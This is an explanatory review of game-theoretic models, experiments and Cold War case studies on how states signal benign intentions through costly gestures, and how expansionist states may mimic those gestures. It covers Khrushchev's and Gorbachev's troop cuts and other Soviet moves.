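Independence also makes the size of the first step less critical. With a reform above the threshold, a security seeker prefers cooperating for its own sake, and a larger reform only adds to its gain. In the window formula, c_s is now negative, so the gesture has no upper limit. A deeply distrusted state can begin with a drastic reform that its rival is sure to notice, instead of searching for an arms cut of exactly the right size.

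The reform must still be something that expansionists dislike. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that expansionists are easier to identify when the reform is independent of security, because they lose their best excuse for refusing it. A government that refuses to scrap its missiles can say it fears attack, but it can less easily give that reason for refusing to release a poet from prison.

#### Domestic and foreign aims must be linked

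The main weakness of domestic gestures is that a reform reveals something about foreign policy only if governments that want the reform are also more likely to be security seekers. Releasing prisoners, unlike giving up missiles, does not directly reduce a state's ability to attack.

Suppose 20 of 100 states are security seekers (t = 0.2), and 80 per cent of security seekers but only 30 per cent of expansionists choose a certain reform. Then 16 security seekers and 24 expansionists adopt it, so trust in a reformer rises from 0.2 to 0.4. This is still below the 0.45 that the receiver needs, with the article's payoffs, before it will cooperate on the main issue. But if trust has reached 0.4 on both sides, a foreign policy gesture such as an arms cut can separate the types, which was impossible at 0.2. The article describes domestic reform as making arms control possible in this way.

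A moderate correlation is enough in the model, though a stronger one conveys more information. Different observers find different reforms reassuring. If Islam gained a larger public role in Turkey, European governments might expect less cooperation from Turkey, while Islamist governments might expect more. For the same reason, an illiberal act can reassure a liberal state, as when American officials welcomed crackdowns on communists during the Cold War.

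The correlation can also fail altogether. An expansionist that wants a more efficient economy to pay for a larger army will adopt market reforms as eagerly as a security seeker. A larger reform would not distinguish the two, because this expansionist loses nothing by adopting it. Receivers therefore need some reason to think a particular reform conflicts with the aims they fear.

#### One side can move first

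In Kydd's model, a distrustful security seeker gains nothing by cooperating alone. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus find an equilibrium in which one side does cooperate alone, but it requires the two sides to be in very different positions.

Suppose A distrusts B and has only a dependent choice to make, such as whether to give B aid. B trusts A moderately and has an independent reform available. In the first round, A defects whether it is a security seeker or an expansionist, and B knows this. B still makes the reform if it is a security seeker, but not if it is an expansionist. If A is a security seeker, it concludes from the reform that B is one too and cooperates in the second round.

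In one of the article's examples, the independence of B's choice is 0.7 and B believes there is a 50% chance that A is a security seeker. A security-seeking B then does better by 0.5 in the first round if it cooperates, even though A is certain to defect. B still knows nothing new about A in the second round, so it will risk cooperating only if its initial trust was at least 0.45. But if its trust is too high, an expansionist in B's position will also be willing to cooperate in the first round so that it can exploit A in the second.

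High trust makes domestic gestures less useful in general, because independence does not reduce an expansionist's gain from a later betrayal. Rapid growth creates the same problem. Domestic reform is most useful when security seekers are afraid to act, and much less useful when expansionists will accept almost any sacrifice to be trusted.

### When expansionists don't know what to copy

Mimicry also requires an expansionist to know what the receiver would find reassuring. An arms cut is obviously reassuring, but a proposal for a development bank is less obviously so, because one receiver might welcome it as help with a shared burden and another might resent it as a bid for influence.

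In *Offsetting Uncertainty*, Haynes and Yoder (2020) model cases in which the receiver's own preferences determine whether it regards an act as cooperative. A sender that is unsure of those preferences has little incentive to misrepresent its own, because a false gesture might not please the receiver. It pursues its real goals instead, and the receiver can learn from its actions. Signals are therefore more credible when both sides are uncertain than when only one is.

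Suppose an expansionist would have to sacrifice 0.9 to make a gesture that could win the receiver's trust, and that this trust is worth B_g = 1.5 to it. If it knew what the receiver wanted, it would gain 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 by mimicking. If it has only an even chance of guessing correctly, B_g is in effect halved to 0.75, and mimicry would leave it worse off by 0.15 on average. A security seeker that does what it would have done anyway sacrifices nothing.

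Expansionists benefit when receivers don't know which issues the sender cares about, but are worse off when they don't know what the receiver wants. A receiver that publishes a detailed list of what would reassure it may help security seekers willing to comply, but it also tells expansionists which gestures to copy.

Haynes and Yoder's argument depends on real doubt about what the receiver wants. The expansionist doesn't have to guess when almost any receiver would see the act as friendly, such as withdrawing troops from the receiver's border. The doubt may also fade as two governments get to know each other. A security seeker that behaves sincerely can still be distrusted if the receiver dislikes the seeker's preferred policy.

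### Giving expansionists something to lose

The receiver can also change the expansionist's choice. *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder, 2019) shows this for a declining power facing a rising one. Yoder finds that retrenchment, or withdrawing from a commitment abroad, can be a source of information, though it is usually seen as a last resort. While the declining power guards a region, even a hostile rising state may leave the region alone. After the declining power withdraws, hostile states are more likely to try to change the regional order, so continued restraint is stronger evidence that a rising state is not hostile.

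Retrenchment works by raising c_g, the cost to an expansionist of each unit of restraint. Suppose the declining power's troops are so strong that this cost is only 0.6 for a rising expansionist. The smallest convincing gesture is then 2.5, more than the 2 that a security seeker would give. If the declining power withdraws and this raises the cost to 1, the smallest convincing gesture falls to 1.5, which a security seeker would give. The receiver bears the risk by leaving part of its own position undefended, so the security seeker doesn't have to make itself any weaker.

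The region has to be tempting enough to draw out an expansionist but not so important that the receiver can't safely lose it. The receiver must also still be strong enough to act on what it learns. *The Uncertainty of Decline*, a study of the same problem, argues that this test lets a declining state fully contain hostile rising states and avoid needless conflict with benign ones. A very patient expansionist might still leave the region alone. If it expects trust to be worth 2.1 and loses 1 for each unit of restraint, only a gesture larger than a security seeker would make will deter it from mimicry. If it does seize the region, the receiver may still wonder whether the expansionist's aims are only local.

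Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* studies the opposite approach, hedging, which is limited containment. Under this policy, an expansionist will face some opposition even if it behaves well, which lowers B_g.

However, hedging also hurts security seekers. If it reduces the value of trust to both types by 20 per cent, the window moves from between 1.5 and 2 to between 1.2 and 1.6. A smaller gesture is now enough, but a closed window would remain closed. If hedging takes 0.3 from each type, the window shrinks to between 1.2 and 1.4, because the loss is proportionally larger for the security seeker. Hedging can open a closed window only if it does proportionally more harm to expansionists, for example by slowing the military growth that they need for conquest and security seekers can do without. It can also help when a security seeker would have cooperated at no loss to itself, because the window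 then has no upper limit.

In *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder argue that limited conflict, which policymakers often regard as destabilising, can help prevent a larger war and make assurances credible when power is shifting. A rising state that remains vulnerable to moderate punishment has less to gain by deceiving its rival. But the punishment has to stay moderate, and in a crisis neither side may be able to guarantee that.

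Other work surveyed by Yoder finds that alliances, transparency and institutions can also make reassurance easier, though again only under limited conditions. Some of these remedies can themselves require more sacrifice than a security seeker can bear. For instance, one way to reassure a prospective ally is to make the sacrifices needed to fight a common rival, which may be too great for a security seeker.

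### Impatient expansionists

Mimicry also takes patience. *A Question of Costliness* (Haynes 2019) studies a receiver that knows neither the sender's goals nor its time horizon (how heavily it weighs the future against the present). This makes gestures harder to interpret, because a year of restraint may be a serious sacrifice for a leader who needs results at once but trivial for one who expects to govern for decades.

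Haynes finds that shorter horizons can make signals more credible, because states become less willing to make the immediate sacrifices that pretending requires. Suppose an expansionist expects to gain 2.1 from being trusted, but not for several years. If it values that future gain at 70 per cent of its full worth, B_g falls to 1.47. With the other numbers unchanged, the window, which was closed, now runs from 1.47 to 2.

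Short horizons can also make things worse by encouraging hedging and leaving a benign state less able to signal its intentions. The formula suggests one way impatience can do harm. If the security seeker is as impatient as the expansionist, trust is worth only 0.7 to it, and the largest gesture it will make falls to 1.4, so there is still no gesture that would tell the two apart. Impatience helps most when the expansionist has to wait for its prize and the security seeker benefits immediately, perhaps by spending less on its army.

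Yoder cites Haynes's model as showing that doubt about more than one of the sender's characteristics makes reassurance harder. But Haynes also finds that such doubt can sometimes support cooperation across a wider range of conditions than doubt about goals alone, so the added uncertainty doesn't always favour the expansionist.

A receiver usually has little influence over a rival's time horizon, but it can look for signs of how long that horizon is. Haynes attributes Germany's open pursuit of naval and colonial expansion from 1897 partly to domestic pressure on Wilhelm II for quick successes. Restraint is better evidence of good intentions when it comes from a government under such pressure than from one that can wait.

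## Experiments with people

The theory so far assumes that agents calculate correctly and that receivers draw the right conclusions from what they see. Experiments can test how close people come to this. Nobody can be sure what governments in historical cases wanted, but an experimenter can decide which subjects are expansionists and count how often they pose as security seekers.

### Kydd's model in the laboratory

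Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's two-round model on 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University's experimental economics laboratory. They ran 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games each and collected 8,046 observations.

In each game, subjects played with a randomly chosen partner, knowing their own type but not their partner's. The chance that a player was a security seeker was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, and the stakes ratio α was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. The second round paid the amounts used in earlier examples, in dollars.

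After the first round, subjects saw what their partner had done and guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right. They also stated how confident they were, from 50 to 100 per cent. Yoder and Haynes used these answers to calculate trust. A guess of "security seeker" with 80 per cent confidence counted as a trust of 0.8, and a guess of "expansionist" with the same confidence counted as 0.2. The players then made their second-round choices.

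Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that two security seekers will always cooperate in the second round. Failure in such an easy test would count heavily against the theory, though success would reveal little about real governments. Yoder and Haynes added the two higher trust levels partly because subjects in preliminary trials with trust at 1/3 had cooperated much less than the model predicts.

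### The stakes mattered as predicted

Both types cooperated less in the first round as the stakes (α) rose. Expansionists' cooperation fell sharply between α = 0.2 and α = 0.4, while security seekers cooperated about equally often at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and less often only above 0.6. The gap between them was therefore widest at intermediate stakes.

As a result, riskier cooperation was better evidence that a player was a security seeker. Security seekers made less than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes (α = 0.2) and nearly 85 per cent at the highest (α = 2). If the three trust levels came up equally often, about half of all players were security seekers, and a security seeker was at most one and a half times as likely as an expansionist to cooperate at the lowest stakes but more than five times as likely at the highest.

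Receivers' trust rose more after a cooperative move when the stakes were higher, and two security seekers who had both cooperated once were more likely to cooperate again.

Second-round cooperation between two security seekers was therefore most common at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts. Across all trust levels, it peaked at just over 40 per cent when α was 0.6. At low stakes, the gesture was too weak as evidence that a player was a security seeker, and at high stakes, too few security seekers made it.

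When trust is 2/3, the model predicts that security seekers will cooperate in the second round whatever the stakes, because they trust their partners enough without any evidence. In the experiment, cooperation at this level of trust still followed the same pattern, rising and then falling as the stakes increased. This suggests that subjects wanted proof even when the odds already favoured cooperating.

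### Much less cooperation than predicted

The size of the effects fits the theory less well. Only 54 per cent of pairs of security seekers cooperated under the most favourable conditions in the experiment, when trust was at its highest level and α was 1. The model predicts 100 per cent, and the gap is larger than the ordinary shortfall expected with human subjects.

Trust also mattered more than Kydd's conclusion suggests. Yoder and Haynes found that when trust was 1/3, 60 to 80 per cent of pairs of security seekers failed to cooperate in the second round, even at stakes between 0.4 and 1. The narrower separating window can't explain all of these failures, because stakes of 0.8 and 1 still lie inside it.

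A better explanation is that, at low trust, a security seeker gains from cooperating only if nearly all the others cooperate too. Suppose t = 1/3 and α = 1, and expansionists all defect in the first round. Over the two rounds, a security seeker earns $1 more by cooperating than by defecting if its partner cooperates, and 33 cents less if its partner defects. It therefore needs at least a 25 per cent chance that its partner will cooperate. Since only a third of partners are security seekers, at least three quarters of those must cooperate. If more than a quarter defect, the rest do better by defecting too. When t = 1/2, cooperating remains the better choice until half of the security seekers defect.

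Yoder and Haynes identified the conditions in which a security seeker would have gained by cooperating first, given how other subjects actually behaved. Security seekers still defected 43.4 per cent of the time in those conditions. At that rate, two security seekers who choose independently will both cooperate in the first round only about 32 per cent of the time.

### Subjects who expected the worst

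These defectors gave up a good deal of money. With trust at 2/3 and α at 0.6, security seekers could expect to earn 91 cents from a game if they cooperated first and 65 cents if they defected.

Subjects who defected drew different conclusions from the same kind of evidence than those who cooperated. When a partner cooperated in the first round, trust rose by an average of 0.254 among subjects who had also cooperated, but by only 0.189 among those who had defected. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators. Some defectors may have disliked risk, but that can't easily explain these differences, because even a very cautious subject earned 50 cents by guessing right.

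Both players moved at the same time, so a partner's cooperation could not have been a response to the subject's choice. Yoder and Haynes conclude that many defectors were irrationally pessimistic. Confusion could produce a similar pattern, since subjects who don't understand the game may both play and guess badly. But subjects' comments indicated that they largely understood it, and their behaviour didn't change much over a session, as it probably would have if they had been still learning the rules or losing interest.

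The lack of improvement with practice may have another cause. A security seeker that defects first because it expects defection frightens its partner, which is then likely to defect in the second round even if it is also a security seeker. The first player sees the defection it expected and has little reason to change its mind.

Yoder and Haynes interpret the results as limited evidence that offensive realism describes some people. If international anarchy forced everyone to assume the worst, as offensive realists claim, subjects facing the same incentives should have been equally pessimistic. Instead, some took the risk and others didn't. Yoder and Haynes therefore look for the causes in individual psychology and national institutions. A few pessimists can still do widespread damage, because their defections give more trusting players a good reason to defect too.

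### Would governments do better?

Officials who deal with rivals for a living may reason more carefully than undergraduates. Yoder and Haynes argue that if even students respond to the stakes in the predicted direction, officials should too. But they add that officials might come closer to the predicted rates of cooperation, in which case reassurance would fail less often among them than it did in the experiment.

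Yoder and Haynes doubt that the difference is large. They recruited from a highly ranked economics programme, whose students may understand incentives better than most people. Work on threats also provides some evidence about elites. Quek cites a study by Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer in which a "super-elite sample" responded to costly signals much as the general public did.

Another limitation is that the expansionists in the laboratory were ordinary students with a financial incentive to exploit their partners. Some may have cooperated at high stakes out of decency, or because a few cents didn't matter to them, which would have made cooperation look less informative than it would be among real expansionists. On the other hand, a betrayed student lost at most $2 in a single round, and a government that could lose its territory may well be more cautious than any of the subjects.

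### Do receivers notice what a signal costs?

In Kydd's model, the cost of cooperating depends on what the partner does. Quek's experiments isolate the cost more cleanly, although they deal with threats. The sender of a threat tries to show that it will fight, whereas a security seeker tries to show that it won't. In both cases, the receiver must judge how much a costly act reveals about what the sender wants.

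*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments on sunk costs. Senders randomly given a strong preference for standing firm were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But receivers backed down less often than the senders expected, and they were equally likely to back down whether or not the sender had sunk a cost.

In two of these experiments, the costly signal cost 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, which in theory was enough that only resolved senders would use it. Receivers should therefore have read a free threat as a sign of weakness and ignored it. But 51 per cent of those who received a free threat in an online experiment yielded, as did 56 per cent in a laboratory experiment at MIT.

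Quek later tested whether larger costs would make more of an impression. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a Country X that threatens war unless Country Z withdraws from disputed territory. Each person read about one of the four types of cost in Quek's classification, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

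| Type of cost | No cost (0) | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. Its credibility ratings were slightly lower, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Quek sees this as support for Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve. A high cost raised credibility for sunk and tied-hands costs, but the evidence that it did so for instalment costs was weak. People may discount costs that the sender will pay only later, or suspect that the sender will never pay them.

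This helps explain the 2016 result, since a cost of 2 made no difference in either set of experiments. It also raises a problem for the theory of partial mimicry, in which the chance that receivers trust a gesture grows in proportion to its size, because the ratings stay flat and then jump. The experiment used only three levels of cost, so it can't show where the jump occurs, but it suggests that a small gesture may win no trust.

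Only reducible costs raised credibility at each step. X had paid a cost that it could recover only by carrying out its threat, and Quek suggests that the prospect of recovering the money made the threat believable whatever the size of the cost. This logic is easier to grasp than that of sunk costs, because the reader can see why X would want to keep its word. With a sunk cost, the reader has to work out what sort of country would have been willing to pay it. Quek's experiments don't test whether people respond to reassurance in the same way, but if they do, a deposit that a state forfeits by attacking might persuade them more than an equal sacrifice that it can never recover.

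However, the ratings for different types of cost cannot safely be compared. The four free threats are equivalent, since each costs X nothing whatever X does, but their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. This difference must come from the wording or from chance, and it is larger than the effect of raising a sunk cost from 0 to 10.

### Peaceful gestures count for less than hostile acts

Survey experiments suggest that conciliatory gestures convince people less readily than threats do. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, compared reactions to another state mobilising and withdrawing parts of its army. Respondents regarded the mobilisation of even a small part as credible evidence of aggression, but didn't regard the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory.

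The study attributes this to negativity bias, the tendency for bad news to influence judgement more than good news. *Bad World*, an article on negativity bias in international politics, argues that the bias leads governments to exaggerate threats and to remember past failures more readily than successes.

Some of this asymmetry is reasonable if expansionists mimic security seekers. Suppose a receiver's trust is 0.5, and 90 per cent of security seekers and 60 per cent of expansionists behave peacefully. Peaceful behaviour should then raise trust only to 0.6, because so many expansionists copy it, while hostile behaviour should lower trust to 0.2, because few security seekers are hostile. A rational receiver would therefore react three times as strongly to the hostile act. But this reasoning applies best to gestures that require little sacrifice from expansionists. An expansionist that withdrew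 most of its army would lose much of its ability to attack, so a receiver that learned nothing from the withdrawal would probably be making a mistake.

### The same gesture can divide its audience

Receivers also differ in how they respond to costly signals. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) studied American reactions to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. In two survey experiments with members of the public, the people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their minds in response to costly signals, so the signals pushed opinions further apart.

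Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism. People readily accept information that fits their wider beliefs and look for reasons to dismiss information that doesn't. Someone who thinks other countries can usually be trusted sees a concession as confirmation, while someone who thinks the opposite may see a trick.

Opinions can also move apart without any bias. If security seekers make a gesture three times as often as expansionists, a receiver whose trust is 0.5 should raise it to 0.75, and one whose trust is 0.1 should raise it to 0.25. Both receivers have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 50. Polarisation alone therefore doesn't prove that the sceptics dismissed the evidence. The sender faces much the same practical problem either way, because the sceptic is still well below a trust threshold of 0.5.

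A sender therefore has to know whom it is trying to convince. A gesture that satisfies a rival's doves may be useless if the rival's hawks are in power or can block an agreement.

### Newer experiments

Receivers may also give costly signals too much credit. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, tested whether people trust a promise more when it takes more effort to make. The promises contained the same information and differed only in the effort they required. Recipients trusted the more laborious promises more often, but their senders were not significantly more trustworthy.

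This fits the earlier result that an equal sacrifice generally can't separate two types when both want trust about equally. Surprisingly, recipients seem to have understood this. When Bradley asked them directly, they did not say that promises that required a greater sacrifice were more likely to be honest, yet they still acted on those promises more often. Perhaps some felt that effort deserved a response. An expansionist could exploit that feeling with a gesture that looks laborious but leaves its ability to attack intact.

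Other recent work studies how people find cooperative partners, often using a public goods game. Players contribute money to a common fund that benefits everyone, so selfish players can share the benefits without contributing. In four studies with 1,440 Americans, *The role of costly commitment signals in assorting cooperators during intergroup conflict* (Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki, 2023) found that costly signals brought more cooperative people together in groups that then competed for resources.

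The cost needed to separate the types can depend on how people make decisions. *Intuitive and deliberative processes underlying commitment signaling for cooperative assortment* reports three studies with 2,223 participants, who could send signals of commitment at various costs before playing a public goods game. Some had to decide quickly, and others had to wait before deciding. Under time pressure, the signals separated cooperators from selfish players only when the cost was high. If the same is true of governments, a small gesture made hurriedly during a crisis may be especially poor evidence that a state seeks only security.

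The study was carried out by members of LEVYNA, a laboratory at Masaryk University that also describes work on why costly religious signals remain reliable. Committed believers may value the social and cooperative benefits they expect from sending such a signal more than other people do. In the terms used earlier, B_s is then larger than B_g, which makes separation easier.

In these experiments, someone looking for a partner can turn down a doubtful candidate and choose another, but a state judging a rival's reassurances can't choose its neighbours. The results are therefore better evidence about who sends costly signals than about how a frightened rival will respond to them.

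### What discounting does to the required sacrifice

Whether security seekers must sacrifice more depends on how receivers discount their honest gestures.

Suppose that, in the running example, 40 per cent of receivers ignore gestures of any size and the rest respond as the theory predicts. A gesture then wins trust only 60 per cent of the time, so its expected value falls from 1 to 0.6 for a security seeker and from 1.5 to 0.9 for an expansionist. The separating window moves from between 1.5 and 2 to between 0.9 and 1.2. The smallest convincing gesture is now smaller because expansionists gain less from mimicry, but the security seeker's net gain still falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

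Now suppose that all receivers respond to gestures but underestimate them. They will trust a sender only if its gesture seems to them to be at least 1.5 units, and they see each unit as less than it is:

| Share of the gesture that receivers credit | Gesture required | Security seeker's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 1.88 | 0.06 |
| 75% | 2 | 0 |
| 60% | 2.5 | none: it will not make the gesture |

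The Quek results for sunk costs look more like this case, because people responded to a high cost but not to a low one. The extra sacrifice is wasted, because a gesture of 1.5 would already have deterred every expansionist.

The lowest share of the true stakes that receivers can credit while a gesture remains worth making, 75 per cent here, equals the waste ratio when receivers judge gestures correctly. The two are equal for any values of the costs and prizes. In Kydd's model, where the waste ratio is 1 − 2t, security seekers with a trust of 0.4 could still reassure each other if receivers credited only a fifth of the true stakes. At a trust of 0.1, receivers would have to credit at least four fifths. Scepticism that does little harm between moderately trusting states can therefore make reassurance impossible between bitter rivals.

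Reassurance is even harder when the audience is divided. Suppose a rival's doves credit 90 per cent of a gesture and its hawks credit 60 per cent. In the running example, a security seeker is willing to sacrifice enough to convince the doves but not the hawks, so it cannot secure an agreement that needs the support of both.

Underestimating a gesture does the least damage when an honest sender loses nothing by making it. For example, a security seeker that intends to keep a treaty can accept twice the penalty for breaking it if the receiver gives the penalty only half credit. A security seeker also loses nothing by making a domestic reform it wants for its own sake, and the reform can reassure the receiver as long as expansionists dislike it. Where neither option is available, a receiver that demands too much will drive security seekers to stop making gestures. It will then see no gestures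 from anyone and may conclude that it was right to be suspicious.

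## Historical cases

Governments have far more to lose than students in a laboratory, so historical cases can show whether real receivers respond to costly gestures as the theory predicts. But historians have to infer a leader's motives partly from later conduct, which may have depended on how others responded. Famous cases are also an unusual sample. Scholars study Gorbachev because the Cold War ended and Hitler because a world war followed, and pay less attention to gestures that changed nothing. Several causes also usually act at once, since a government cutting its army may have a new leader and a failing economy. Case studies are therefore better for learning how receivers reasoned, which archives often record in detail, than for measuring how much a given sacrifice increases trust.

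Judging each case requires knowing what the sender gave up, how much this harmed the sender, how much it would have harmed an expansionist, and what the receiver concluded.

### Khrushchev's troop cuts

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced four unilateral cuts in his armed forces: 640,000 troops in August 1955, 1.2 million in May 1956, 300,000 in January 1958 and another 1.2 million in January 1960. In *Getting Your Message Across*, a Boston College dissertation, Bowen (2021) used American archives to trace how the Eisenhower administration interpreted the 1956 and 1960 cuts.

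On the face of it, these cuts would have been a major sacrifice for an expansionist. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that only the threat of nuclear retaliation kept the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe, and a state that hoped to invade would have been unlikely to send so many soldiers home.

In 1956, however, American officials thought the Soviet troop cut removed little offensive power. They didn't know how large the Soviet army was, so they couldn't tell how much smaller it would become. (Analysts long accepted a figure of 5.76 million for 1955, but it was wrong. Declassified Soviet documents put the authorised strength at 4.8 million.) Secretary of State John Foster Dulles later pointed out that trained men could return to the ranks at once if weapons were waiting for them. Intelligence analysts expected new tactics to make Soviet forces more effective in a nuclear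 war. Eisenhower thought the Soviets were only copying cuts that the United States had already made. If these officials were right, an expansionist state would have lost little by making the same cut.

Khrushchev didn't think his troop cuts made the Soviet Union much less safe. He believed nuclear weapons now protected the country, and he wanted the men and money for the civilian economy. He also told the Danish prime minister that the cuts would make it hard for Western governments to justify NATO to their voters. Bowen treats the cuts as sincere, and there is good evidence that Khrushchev wanted better relations with the West. But an expansionist would have welcomed a weaker NATO at least as much.

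Dulles thought the burden of defence spending had forced the Soviets to cut their forces. A forced cut reveals nothing about a state's goals, so on this view too the gesture was worthless as evidence. That autumn, Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary, which did not change American views of Soviet intentions.

The 1960 cut would have removed about a third of the armed forces, including 250,000 officers. This time, American officials largely accepted the figures. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, reported that Soviet forces would fall to about 2.42 million, below the 2.5 million that a recent official study had recommended as a minimum for the United States. According to Bowen, officials saw that Khrushchev was defying his own generals and recognised the cut as a genuine attempt to show defensive aims. Yet they didn't conclude that Soviet intentions had changed. Khrushchev had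 told the Western powers in 1958 to leave West Berlin within six months, and his nuclear forces were growing.

The Americans probably underestimated how much Khrushchev gave up by making this cut. He justified it by pointing to his new missile force, and an American estimate put the Soviet arsenal at between 140 and 200 intercontinental missiles by 1961. But the Soviet Union had four ready for use when he announced the cut. To show how much he was giving up, he would have had to admit how weak he was. His boasts about missiles may have helped to deter an attack, but they also made his concessions look smaller than they were.

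### Gorbachev's steps

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, made a longer and more varied series of gestures.

| Step | What the Soviet Union gave up | What an expansionist would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals to stop nuclear tests and missile deployments, 1985 | Little that it could not resume | Little |
| Domestic reforms, from 1986 | Some of the Communist Party's control over speech, the economy and elections | Control at home, but no weapons |
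| INF Treaty, December 1987 | All its land-based missiles of intermediate range: 1,846, against 846 American ones | A means of threatening Western Europe, and some of the secrecy needed for cheating |
| Withdrawal from Afghanistan, 1988–89 | A military position and support for a client government | A foothold, though a costly one |
| UN speech, December 1988 | 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks, including six tank divisions in Eastern Europe | Much of its ability to attack the West at short notice |
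| Acceptance of the Eastern European revolutions, 1989 | Its control of the region | Its forward bases and its allies' armies |

*Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh 2007) summarises how Kydd applied his reassurance model to these events. Kydd sampled opinion from politicians, commentators and newspaper editorials, and found that the 1985 proposals had little effect on what Americans believed. Trust rose among both liberals and conservatives, including President Reagan, when Gorbachev accepted the American demand to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, left Afghanistan, cut his conventional forces and let the Eastern European governments fall. The theory predicts this if an expansionist would have found these later steps much more costly than the earlier ones.

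*Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) describes how the first Reagan administration interpreted even a pattern of Soviet compliance with treaties as mimicry that concealed cheating, which made ordinary good behaviour useless as evidence. The INF Treaty placed American inspectors on Soviet territory, making it harder to cheat in secret, so compliance became more informative.

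Wheeler and colleagues dispute the view that such inspections replace trust. Inspections expose the state that admits them, so they argue that Gorbachev would not have accepted them unless he had already begun to trust Reagan. They trace this trust to the leaders' first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, where both promised not to seek military superiority. Soon afterwards, the Soviet official Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that the arms race was continuing but that he could sense a turning point in international relations. Wheeler and colleagues' main test of trust is a leader's willingness to accept vulnerability. Signing the treaty meets that test but can't show that trust came first, so the diary is useful as earlier evidence.

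#### Did the convincing steps put the Soviet Union in danger?

The troop cut Gorbachev announced at the United Nations was less than half the size of Khrushchev's last one, but it included tanks and river-crossing units that an attack on Western Europe would have needed from the start. This cut fits Kydd's argument about the separating window well. By 1988, a vast nuclear arsenal protected the Soviet Union, so a security seeker could give up these units without much fear of invasion, while an expansionist would have lost its best means of attack.

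Montgomery argues that proving good intentions often makes a state more vulnerable, and illustrates this with the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War, Khrushchev's cuts, and Gorbachev's arms policies. On this reasoning, Khrushchev's 1956 cut carried too little risk to convince anyone, and Gorbachev had to go much further.

The record supports Montgomery in one respect, since cautious steps failed under both leaders. It is less clear that the convincing steps endangered the Soviet Union in the way his argument implies. No rival attacked it. It broke up in 1991, largely because of internal conflicts that Gorbachev's reforms had released, and he had not expected the breakup. A security seeker with better foresight might have refused the same steps, so Gorbachev's willingness to take them doesn't prove that most security seekers in his position could have borne the consequences.

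#### Reforms at home

Another explanation puts more weight on Gorbachev's domestic reforms, which carried less risk of exploitation than arms cuts. The order of events supports this. Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986, a year before the INF Treaty. Secretary of State George Shultz recalled that this impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. In April 1987, Shultz and Gorbachev discussed Soviet economic reform at length while their governments were still negotiating over missiles. When Margaret Thatcher met Gorbachev later that year, journalists noticed that she emphasized his reforms almost as much as the arms talks.

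The reforms probably made the treaty easier to reach. But it's hard to separate their influence from that of the negotiations, and some of the testimony comes from memoirs written after the Cold War had ended peacefully. An expansionist might also have reformed the economy to pay for a stronger army later. In January 1989, weeks after the UN speech, President Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, still suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance, as Khrushchev had openly hoped to do with his own cuts.

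The reforms and the arms cuts may have been more convincing together than either would have been alone. An expansionist that only needed a rest might have cut its arms, but it had little reason to free the press. Reforms alone could have come from an expansionist that wanted a more productive war economy, but such a state had little reason to give up its tanks.

Even when a gesture raises trust, the receiver's policy may not reflect it. Walsh points out that the United States agreed to restructure NATO in ways that would reassure the Soviet Union, but offered little economic aid. Walsh argues that this was because Bush and the Democrats who controlled Congress agreed on political cooperation, but Bush wanted much smaller economic concessions and could block larger ones. A sender that judged its success by the aid it received would have underestimated how far American opinion had moved.

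### Political risk as evidence of sincerity

Bowen argues that receivers care about who will bear any losses from a gesture. A dictator can often shift the losses from a failed concession onto the population, so even a large loss to the state may not impress receivers. They are more likely to believe leaders who risk their own positions by defying generals, security services or hardliners in the ruling party.

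Bowen examined whether senior American officials believed that each of nine Soviet gestures was a genuine attempt to show benign intentions. Six of the gestures involved either arms control, which represents tied hands, or troop cuts, which represent sunk costs. The other three were attempts to reduce tension.

| Year | Gesture | Type | Did US officials believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Nuclear arms control proposal | Tied hands | No |
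| 1955 | Austrian State Treaty, which ended the occupation of Austria | Reduced tension | No |
| 1956 | Troop cut | Sunk cost | No |
| 1960 | Troop cut | Sunk cost | Yes |
| 1972 | SALT I agreements on nuclear arms | Tied hands | Yes |
| 1972 | Basic Principles Agreement on superpower relations | Reduced tension | No |
| 1975 | Helsinki Accords on European security and human rights | Reduced tension | Yes |
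| 1979 | SALT II treaty on nuclear arms | Tied hands | Yes |
| 1988 | Troop cut | Sunk cost | Yes |

The Helsinki Accords offer some of the best support for the argument. To get Western recognition of Europe's borders, Soviet leaders had to accept provisions on human rights and the free movement of people and ideas, which the KGB strongly opposed. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had doubted that they would agree to terms that might weaken their rule. Bowen finds that their agreement persuaded Kissinger they were sincere.

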